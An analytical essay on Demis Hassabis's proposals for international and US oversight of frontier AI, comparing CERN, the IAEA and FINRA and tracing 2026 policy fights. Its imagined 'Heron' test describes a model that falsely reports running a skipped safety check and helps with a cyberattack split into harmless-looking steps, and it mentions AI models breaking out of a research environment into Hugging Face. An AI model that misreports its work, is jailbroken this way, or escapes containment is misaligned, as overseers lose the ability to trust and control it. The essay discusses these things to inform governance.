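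The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent for that kind of agreement. Governments signed it in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. It restricted the chemicals responsible, which only a few companies made. But those companies could develop substitutes and keep selling refrigerants, whereas AI developers have no safer product that does the same work as a highly autonomous agent.

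Having few producers also gives the governments that host them a great deal of power over everyone else. The United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the UN panel's members, according to New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts to Guide Governance*. In January 2026, it announced that it was leaving the IPCC. A global panel can still inform the other countries, but most of them have no frontier developer to regulate.

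The panel's independence is also in dispute. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN requires members to disclose their interests and says it does not review or approve their findings. Disclosure helps readers judge possible bias but does not remove it. Because the field has so few large funders, experts with no connection to any of them will be hard to find.

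### A warning from a producer

The scientists who led the early warnings about climate change did not sell coal or oil. Hassabis, by contrast, was running one of the largest AI developers when he made the comparison, and Schmidt and Suleyman also had careers in the industry. Critics object that such people are helping to produce the risk they warn about, and that they can reduce it without waiting for an international body.

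Das made a version of this point by comparing the interview with Google's treatment of its own researchers. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the company's work on AI ethics, lost their jobs after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its standards for publication and that Gebru had resigned. Both left before Google put Hassabis in charge of its merged AI groups, so their departures are poor evidence about him, but they do suggest that a company may welcome research on AI's risks in general and resist research that criticises its own products.

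Das also reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had just announced a joint $10 million fund for AI safety research, which Hassabis welcomed. The money was useful to researchers, but it was tiny for companies of that size and too small to match the response that his comparison with climate change implied.

Hassabis can still be right despite this objection. An oil executive who called for an IPCC in 1988 would have been right, and his support would have helped. But people would also have asked how much oil his company planned to pump, and it is fair to ask Google a similar question about its models.

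### Can AI help to solve climate change?

Hassabis also presents AI as part of the answer to climate change. Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* reports that DeepMind has applied machine learning to nuclear fusion in the hope of producing cheap, zero-carbon energy. He thinks AGI could make energy abundant. If he is right, the benefit could far outweigh the emissions from building AI, but those emissions are already occurring and no commercial fusion power station is operating yet.

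Google reported emissions of 11.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2024, 51% more than in 2019, although it had set out to halve them by 2030. That total leaves out some of its indirect emissions. Google cut emissions from its data centres' energy use by 12% in 2024, partly by buying more clean power, even though the centres used 27% more electricity.

Google's total emissions are equivalent to about 0.03% of the carbon dioxide the world emits from fossil fuels, so their growth has little effect on the climate by itself. It matters more as an example of how a company behaves when a voluntary target conflicts with a race to build AI. Google's safety commitments are also largely voluntary and face pressure from the same race.

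## What would bodies modelled on CERN and the IAEA do for AI?

A CERN for AI would bring together leading researchers from many countries to take the last steps to AGI carefully, instead of racing each other. An IAEA for AI would look for dangerous projects elsewhere and alert governments. Together they would address both of Hassabis's risks, but neither body exists. The joint laboratory would need companies to share their most valuable secrets, and the inspectors would need the United States and China to let them in.

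### One proposal in three parts

In October 2023, Hassabis told the Guardian that bodies modelled on CERN and the IAEA might follow a scientific panel like the IPCC. By 2025 he had specified a role for each. Researchers would collaborate on the final stage of AGI as physicists do at CERN, the European laboratory. A body like the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor unsafe projects and deal with them. He also wanted a wider body of states to decide how people use the finished systems.

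The joint laboratory is mainly a remedy for loss of control. If the best researchers all worked on one project, they could take time to test it, and stop when a test went badly, without a rival overtaking them. Inspectors would help with both loss of control and misuse, since a project can be unsafe because its owners are careless or because they want a weapon.

The body of states deals with the power that an obedient AGI would give whoever controlled it. The CERN part of the plan, a single joint laboratory, would concentrate that power, which makes the body of states more necessary.

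Hassabis described the laboratory most fully at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, in remarks that appear in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He wanted philosophers, social scientists and economists to work there with the engineers and help work out what people want from the technology. He said it had been "always my dream" that researchers would collaborate this way as AGI came near. By then several companies were racing to build it. In July, Semafor reported, he wrote that people were not giving themselves "the time and space" to get it right.

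Hassabis's more recent requests are smaller. In Dublin in October 2026, he called for an international body to set safety standards, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). Such a body would check what companies build, but the companies would still work separately.

He has also compared a quite different body to the IAEA. Over the summer he discussed a new safety body with US officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and likened it to the IAEA when talking to his peers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026). In public he compared his proposed US standards body to FINRA, the American brokers' regulator. FINRA is the closer match, since an industry-funded US body would have no right to inspect a laboratory in China.

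### Four institutions, and their weaknesses

Some of Hassabis's staff had examined such bodies before he spoke to the Guardian. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions. Three of its eleven authors, including Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. The others included Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and several universities.

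| Institution | Models for it | What it would do | Weaknesses the authors admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | Little research to draw on; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA; the UN's civil aviation agency | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | Slow standard-setting; states may not join; hard to decide which systems to cover |
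| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Acquire or build advanced AI and share it among countries | May spread dangerous technology; access alone may not help poor countries |
| AI Safety Project | CERN; the fusion project ITER | Carry out safety research on a large scale | Draws safety researchers away from AI companies; companies may refuse access to their models |

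The AI Safety Project is modelled on CERN, but it would do much less than the laboratory Hassabis wants. Its researchers would study how to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse while companies kept building them. Hassabis's laboratory would build the final system itself, which makes it closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative. A safety laboratory could help every company in the race but could not slow the race down. Building the final system jointly could end the race, but only if all the important developers joined.

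Ho and colleagues do not argue that these four institutions are the best ones, and they leave open whether a joint safety project would be the most effective way to make AI safer.

### What physicists share at CERN

European governments founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators cost more than any one of them could afford. Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, counted 23 member states in its analysis of the idea of a CERN for AI, and Estonia and Slovenia have since joined. Members pay roughly in proportion to the size of their economies. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has one vote, and the council decides most questions by simple majority. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

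An AI version of CERN would have to share computing power, staff, training data and models. The computing power might be the easiest part. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent about a decade designing and building CERN's Large Hadron Collider, whereas an AI laboratory could start with one hall of chips and add more. Chatham House still expects building up the computing power to take time and money, because suitable chips are scarce.

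Sharing the models would be harder. A visiting researcher with full access could copy a model's weights or learn how to build a similar one, which companies have commercial reasons to prevent. Ho and colleagues suggest giving different researchers different levels of access. Researchers can often test a model's behaviour without seeing its weights, and those who study its internal workings may not need the newest model. These arrangements are sensible for safety research, but a laboratory working on the last steps to AGI would need the newest models.

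Private companies own the best AI systems and employ many of the best people, whereas none were competing with CERN to discover the Higgs boson. A public AI laboratory that started from nothing would be behind, and Chatham House warns that this could make it less attractive to the researchers it needed. A laboratory that relied on companies for its models might instead come under their influence. CERN's voting rules offer some protection against that, since no company has a vote and no country has more than one.

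CERN's openness is also a poor fit for Hassabis's plan. Publishing how to build AGI would give the instructions to every bad actor he worries about. Ho and colleagues propose publishing findings about safety and licensing commercially valuable ones to member states. These two kinds of findings will often be hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more commercially valuable. But a secretive laboratory would lack one of the qualities that made it easy for countries to trust CERN.

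Chatham House is sympathetic to a CERN for AI focused on safety research, but suspects it could address only some of the risks. Some dangers only become apparent once people use a system for a particular purpose, and better engineering does not settle whose values the system should follow. Chatham House also warns that the institution may prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". Its criticism applies even more to Hassabis's version, which would do the same safety research and also build AGI.

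### A European CERN for AI

The most detailed plan, from Brussels, is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), which puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. It proposes a research structure modelled on ARPA, the US defence research agency, rather than on CERN. ARPA's programme directors have wide freedom to choose and fund outside teams. The new body's own teams would do the work that needs more secrecy. The European Union would provide much of the money, and member countries would keep ultimate control.

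The sum is large for public research but small for frontier AI, where Microsoft alone planned to spend 80 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that money is not decisive, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had achieved good results with relatively few resources. Lower resource needs may have made a European laboratory more plausible, but they also make a worldwide agreement harder to enforce, because smaller projects are easier to hide.

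The CERN-style institution proposed by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, would add a competitor to the AI race rather than end it, though it might well build safer systems than its competitors. Its founding members would be EU countries and close partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, not the United States or China. Its purposes include European growth and security as well as trustworthy AI. France, Germany and the European Commission have planned something similar, a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative that was due to start in early 2026. The Centre supports that initiative as a way for Europe to do its own frontier research.

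### How the IAEA finds out who is cheating

The IAEA began work in 1957, but its inspectors get most of their authority from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise in the treaty not to acquire them, and each signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. The government then declares all its nuclear material and its location. Inspectors visit, measure the material, take samples and compare the results with the country's records. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

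The IAEA's inspections depend on measuring quantities of nuclear material. The agency plans them to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly the amount someone might need to make a bomb. But these checks cannot find material that a government never declared. In 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, and the agency later drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

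The IAEA cannot punish anyone. If its board concludes that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In 1992, inspectors' samples from North Korea did not match the country's declarations about its plutonium, and the board reported it to the Security Council the following year. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors detected the problem early, but governments failed to stop the programme in the 13 years after the report, a much longer period than the two or three years Hassabis thinks remain before AGI.

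Countries accept inspections partly because the treaty promises them help with peaceful nuclear technology. Ho and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI. Countries that joined could get access to advanced models or computing power. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries without certification, much as countries refuse flights from those with inadequate aviation standards.

### What would AI inspectors count?

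Chips are the best thing for AI inspectors to track in place of plutonium, because they are physical objects, only a few countries make the most advanced ones, and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments could declare their large data centres, and inspectors could check how many chips each one contained. Ho and colleagues describe such inspections as only "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards", and caution that more intrusive monitoring would make agreement harder.

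Inspectors would want to know about training runs, the long computations that produce new models, as well as the number of chips, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Developers could register large runs in advance, and monitoring software might check them without revealing how the model works. Governments would have to trust that software not to pass their secrets to rivals.

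Model weights are the hardest to inspect because, unlike plutonium, they can be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place. Inspectors could confirm that a laboratory had a model, but not that nobody else did. Once a developer has released the weights publicly, there would be little point in counting copies.

Even the chip count would become less useful over time, because the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model can shrink quickly, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today and that number falls at the same rate, it will need 1,000 in two years and 100 in four. An agency would then either miss more dangerous projects each year by watching only the largest data centres,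 or keep lowering its threshold and have to inspect thousands of ordinary businesses.

Nuclear inspectors can also measure the difference between most civilian fuel and weapons material. Power stations usually run on uranium that is less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use around 90%. AI inspectors would have no such test, because a system built to find cures can also find toxins, which is Hassabis's example of misuse. Ho and colleagues add that billions of people already use AI, and that the most advanced models of a year earlier were outdated and widely available by the time they wrote. An AI agency would have to keep deciding which systems were dangerous enough to oversee.

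The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests another gap in inspections that only count chips. OpenAI was a well-known company running a test in its own research environment, so a chip count would have found nothing wrong. The problem was an inadequate barrier between the models and the internet. Inspectors would have had to examine OpenAI's safety procedures to catch it, which is more like bank supervision than the IAEA's checks on nuclear material.

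But politics may be a bigger obstacle than measurement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, which do not have to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The same five can veto Security Council sanctions. An AI agency with the same rules would have the least authority over the two countries with the most advanced AI.

Arms control between the superpowers may be a better model for those two countries. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases even though neither government trusted the other. Ho and colleagues are less hopeful, noting that negotiations over verification are always difficult and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. But they think that automated monitoring might reduce the fear of espionage, and that the major powers could share an interest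 in the safety of advanced AI.

### Would he pause if everyone else did?

At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, and described his idea of a CERN for AI. But he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reports that he had already called cooperation difficult in London in June 2025.

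Campaigners for AI safety applauded Hassabis's answer. The journalist Robert Wright, in a newsletter quoted by New Savanna, called it "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. He was right that Hassabis gave up nothing by saying it, but the answer may still have value, depending on what the companies want.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all slowed. If this is right, Hassabis's answer means little without enforcement, because Google would gain by breaking its word.

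But a company that fears losing control of AGI may prefer slowing down to racing, as long as its rivals slow down too. Each company then has to trust the others to slow down, and it helps if their leaders say publicly that they would join a pause. Outsiders can't tell from these statements alone whether a company would really prefer to slow down. Inspections would help in either case, because they would reveal whether companies were keeping to the pause.

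Since January, Hassabis's condition has come closer to being met, at least among American companies. In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, and Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had said a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible. In July, both companies backed a petition on "pacing" AI development signed by 1,224 AI workers, according to Semafor. Fortune (2026) reported that the petition called on Washington to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible. The petition did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

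In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier development to slow, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Hassabis now has fewer companies to wait for, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the July petition, and Chinese developers would also have to join.

Under Hassabis's July proposal, a US body could coordinate a slowdown, which gave him a way to carry out what he had supported. But Google will give up nothing until it delays a model because of the proposal. Google could make its offer easier to test by stating which rivals would have to join a pause, how long it would last and what evidence of compliance it would accept.

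Hassabis's argument for waiting is that a pause by one lab would achieve little. He later gave a similar reason for not signing the 2023 open letter that asked AI labs for a six-month moratorium. Only the signatories would have stopped, he said, and nobody would have checked whether they had. He also thought a long moratorium could make things worse because chips would keep improving. After ten years, a lone programmer might have the power of a data centre at home and be able to do what only a few large companies can do now.

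The point about chips is good, but it also counts against a worldwide pause. If every lab stopped training models for ten years and chip makers carried on, the same programmer would appear. The argument is much weaker against a six-month pause. If he favours a long worldwide pause, he needs controls on chips as well as on AI companies.

The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, rejected the idea that companies must wait for one another. He wrote that a lab should slow down if its unreleased models were frightening enough, and "stop pretending" it needed "anyone else's permission". The quotation comes from nuclear-news' *Trump rejects AI giants’ warnings of existential threat* (2026), which reproduces an article from the Russian state outlet RT. Sacks also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting to form a cartel.

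After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped training the model involved. This did not slow its rivals, but it reduced the danger from that model. Hassabis is therefore right that a single lab cannot end the race, but a lab that pauses can still protect people from its own systems. If Google lost control of a model, the harm would be much the same whether or not its competitors had also been rushing.

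### Where governments stand

The clearest official support for a new body came in September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, contains the text and first signatures. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, and the European Commission, had signed by the next day. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

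The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds of ability.

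That institution would do much of what Hassabis wants from his IAEA-style body and his body of states. The signatories did not ask for CERN-style joint research on AGI. They asked governments only to explore the idea of the institution, and did not specify the thresholds, what inspectors could see, or what would happen to a country that refused them entry. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination at the UN. But in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

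Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. An agreement without the United States and China would leave out the countries that matter most for frontier AI. The signatories could still require tests before a model is sold in their markets, but those tests would not cover a model that an American or Chinese lab used only internally.

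The US government has been the most openly opposed to slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reply to the companies' appeals: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump acknowledged in September that some safeguards were possible but insisted that the country had to stay ahead of China.

On 29 September he announced a voluntary agreement with several technology companies, which promised strong internal controls, independent audits and board supervision. Trump called it "morally binding". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objected that the agreement had no effective means of enforcement and would make international oversight harder. The objection about enforcement is fair, but independent audits could give a later international body something to build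 on if the auditors publish their findings.

Hassabis proposed a US-led system in July, but China has called for a global AI body open to all countries and not led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Such a body would have more legitimacy, but Ho and colleagues point out that broad membership tends to slow decisions. They suggest that smaller groups of leading AI states may have to deal with urgent risks at first.

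Britain did not sign the September statement, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The United States and China are both members, so he would at least be meeting with both governments, and neither of Hassabis's institutions could work without them.

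## Why did he propose a US standards body in 2026, and what became of it?

Hassabis proposed the standards body because he thought AGI was only a few years away and the US government had begun restricting AI models without settled rules. He wanted an organisation funded mostly by industry and overseen by the government to test the most capable models before release. It does not exist yet. The White House drafted an order to create something similar, but it stalled in August 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a version without government oversight.

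### The freeze of June 2026

The United States already had a voluntary review system when Hassabis published his plan. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The original draft had allowed 90 days. The White House had called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had persuaded officials to put it on hold.

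The same month, the government took a much harder line with Anthropic. It used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using the company's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reproduced in Claims Journal, describes these events. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating with officials who had no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first gave GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies thought the government's moves were excessive for the safety problems it had found.

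Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown was "a bit of a wake-up call", though he had already spent months privately briefing the administration, the heads of other labs and European officials about his proposal. The crackdown gave the other companies a practical reason to listen, because a lab can plan a launch around a 30-day review much more easily than around an order that arrives overnight. He wanted the new body to be working within months, ideally "before year-end".

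### The two risks in his essay

Hassabis published his essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It presents his two usual risks in the order he expected them. He wrote that frontier models already posed challenges for cybersecurity, and that nuclear and biological threats "may soon emerge". These are mainly dangers of misuse. He placed loss of control later, "on the horizon", when people would need strong safeguards to stay in charge of agents that improve themselves. He also expected problems that nobody could yet identify. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed a week later, did not fit this order, although the models involved were not improving themselves.

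He blamed the lack of preparation on "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". He wrote that progress was outpacing understanding and that even experts disagreed about what would happen. He nevertheless expected AI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. These views are good reason to want tests and the option of slowing down, but not to want AI development to stop. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) contrasts this indirectly with "Plan A", a blueprint from influential researchers who want countries to coordinate a delay in building superintelligence. Under Hassabis's proposal, a slowdown was an option the body could use if needed.

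### How the plan would work

The Standards Body would first decide which models to examine by choosing a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and setting a required score on each. A model that reached those scores would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether its weights were open or closed. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. Hassabis thought companies would want the label because it would show that their models mattered.

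Companies with such models would at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The Standards Body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It would also check whether agents tried to get around their guardrails or showed signs of deception. Developers would have to follow practices such as digitally watermarking AI-generated images and having models reason in text that people can read.

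Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wrote that this change "could quickly follow", but he did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. That is a weak point, because a company that prefers the voluntary system can always find another fault in the tests, and the faults will often be real when the tests are this new.

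The Standards Body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace those that had become too easy. It would initially write them with the labs, then later develop its own and keep them secret, so that a company could not train a model to do well on the tests without making it any safer. Outside auditors would help with the assessments.

Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money, since good researchers and large-scale testing are expensive. He told Axios that independent experts, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, should hold a majority on the board to protect the body from its funders. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats.

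The Standards Body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the dangers grew. This is the boldest and least developed part of the plan. Hassabis did not propose a trigger for a slowdown, a limit on its length, or a penalty for a lab that ignored it.

### An imaginary model goes through the process

Suppose a company plans to release a model called Heron on 1 October. Heron scores above the thresholds, so the company gives the Standards Body access on 1 September. The testers ask Heron to find flaws in software and to help with dangerous biology. They also give it long tasks in a sealed environment and watch what it does. Heron refuses to help with a cyberattack when they ask directly, but it helps when they split the attack into harmless-looking steps. In one long task, it reports running a safety check that it skipped.

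While the system is voluntary, the company can fix these problems, delay the launch or release Heron on 1 October anyway. Bad publicity might deter it, but the Standards Body could not stop it. Once a pass is compulsory, the company cannot deploy Heron in the United States until it has dealt with the failures. It improves the safeguards, Heron passes, and the launch is two weeks late.

In November a user discovers a new way around the safeguards. Under Hassabis's plan, the company works with the Standards Body to fix such critical flaws after release. This may take only days if Heron runs on the company's own servers. But if Heron is an open-weight model, the fix won't change copies people have already downloaded, so the September tests needed to catch nearly everything.

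The plan would not have protected anyone from Heron before 1 September, while only its developer was using it. This is a serious gap in protection against loss of control. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a prototype OpenAI never meant to release, so it might never have reached the Standards Body. Google's framework requires approval for some high-risk uses inside the company, and Hassabis could have included a similar rule. His plan only recommends that labs maintain strong internal security.

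The thresholds could also be a problem. Hassabis wanted them to "keep pace with evolving AI capabilities". If they rise whenever the best models improve, a model as capable as today's Heron might be exempt in two years, even though it could help a criminal just as much. Hassabis warned that open-source models could have dangerous abilities within 18 months, and a developer a year behind the leaders might fall below the threshold by then. The Standards Body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities, separate from the one that defines the frontier.

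The schedule would be tight, too. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon 28 days after it released Gemini 4 Argon. With a full 30-day review, Google would have had to submit Carbon two days before Argon came out.

### How FINRA works, and where the likeness fails

FINRA is a private organisation that does much of the work of a government regulator. Firms that sell shares and bonds to the American public generally have to join it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules on how these firms treat customers, inspects the firms, and can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, approves these rules and can overturn the penalties. In effect, the SEC delegates its oversight of brokers to FINRA, according to Claims Journal.

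Such a body is attractive for AI because it can pay technical experts more than a government usually does and change its tests without waiting for Congress. But FINRA's power comes from federal law. A broker expelled from FINRA can lose his livelihood, while an AI company that left a voluntary standards body could keep selling its models. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms and can punish any of them without endangering its budget. A body for frontier AI might depend on three or four companies for funding, so losing even one would put its budget at risk.

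FINRA's job is also different, since it mostly checks whether firms follow known rules. AI testers would have to predict what a new model might do in anyone's hands. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy point out that there is no settled science for this. Nguyen was formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised the US government's standards institute on AI. The three also note that a certificate describes a model at one moment, but developers keep changing their systems.

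Their most original point is that the tests themselves could produce information valuable to national security. No FINRA inspection has ever done that, but a frontier AI test might reveal a new way to attack a power grid. The testing body would also be a prime target for spies because it would have early access to every leading lab's models. The public could not check its work if it kept too much secret, but if it avoided sensitive subjects, the United States might first learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary.

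Nguyen and her colleagues thought a body modelled on FINRA could be a reasonable choice, but their main worry was its funding. The nearest precedent they found was the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They recommended that no money from AI companies go towards deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". Companies could instead pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use.

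This would improve on Hassabis's majority-independent board, because even independent board members have to worry about the budget. But someone else would have to pay for writing the standards. Congress could fund this work, though that would expose the body to yearly arguments over spending. Private donors may have interests in AI companies, as the dispute over the UN panel's funding links showed.

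### Why he started with one country

After years of calling for international oversight, Hassabis asked the United States to take "the first step". He wrote that its economic and technical standing put it in a good position to do so, and he hoped its framework would lead other countries to agree on how to manage the most serious risks. He and Dario Amodei had already called for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit in June, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* (2026).

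He did not explain in the essay why he had stopped waiting for a global agreement, but the reasons are fairly clear. He had twice called international cooperation difficult in 2025, and by his own forecast little time was left. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, and the freeze had shown that its government could act within a day. A compulsory test for the US market would also affect foreign companies that wanted American customers, without requiring their governments to sign anything.

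The disadvantage is that other countries might not trust the results. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expected allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. They thought the public would distrust it too if it tested only for what companies and security agencies feared, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. A developer that did not need American customers could avoid the test.

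### Praise, and objections from several directions

The industry's response was unusually warm. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the plan, according to Claims Journal. The Information also reported praise from the Block co-founder Jack Dorsey and the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya, but its columnist Martin Peers doubted that their compliments would "get us far". Peers's doubt was reasonable, because Musk had helped to delay a voluntary review order in May and two months later was praising a plan for reviews that would eventually be compulsory. Musk may have preferred a body in which industry had a larger role, or he may have found the plan easy to support because it did not yet require anything of him.

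Amodei wanted a stronger regulator with the power to block unsafe models. He modelled it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Hassabis's body, in its final form, would also block models, at least from the US market, so the two men differed mainly over who should hold that power and how soon. A government agency does not depend on the industry it regulates for funding, but it can still depend on that industry for expertise. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

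The advocacy group ARI took a position closer to Amodei's. Its *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes a federal regulator that would set binding standards, which could never be lowered. The government could also intervene in an emergency, subject to prompt court review, and the system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would avoid the uncertain step from voluntary to compulsory tests in Hassabis's plan, but Congress would first have to pass a law, and he wanted his standards body working within months.

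Sacks had the opposite objection. After the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July, he called it "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. A 30-day review would presumably reduce American companies' lead, though by much less than the 90 days in the White House's original draft. The reduction would be smaller still if officials would otherwise freeze models without warning.

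Other critics feared that the biggest companies would capture the body and use it to shield themselves from competitors and strict rules. The Next Web asked whether an organisation funded by the labs could ever tell them to stop. In a September blog post, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes the post, in which he agreed that AI needed guardrails and wrote that the dispute was "over who writes them". Gomez has his own interest in the matter because Cohere competes with these labs, but his question is still important.

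The rules could be especially hard on developers of open-weight models. A test might reasonably give a company credit for monitoring its users and fixing problems after release, which an open-weight developer cannot do. Google's Gemini would then pass more easily than an equally capable open model. Hassabis offered open-source developers representation on the board, where they could argue their case, though the board could still decide against them.

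### How the White House order stalled

The US government at first moved quickly. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. It was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies that found the government's approach inconsistent. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or how the SEC, which oversees financial markets, would supervise work on AI.

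In August, officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, cites a Politico report that Zuckerberg called Trump in the week of 17 August to raise concerns about a national AI regulator. By early September, the White House was choosing between a body like FINRA and a voluntary scheme modelled on Hollywood's film ratings. Studios created the ratings system themselves, and a rating tells audiences what to expect without preventing a film's release.

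Meanwhile, Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* on 28 August that officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models, which Nvidia and other technology companies opposed. By then the draft order had stalled. It had not won enough support inside the administration, and Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed it. 李 reported in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

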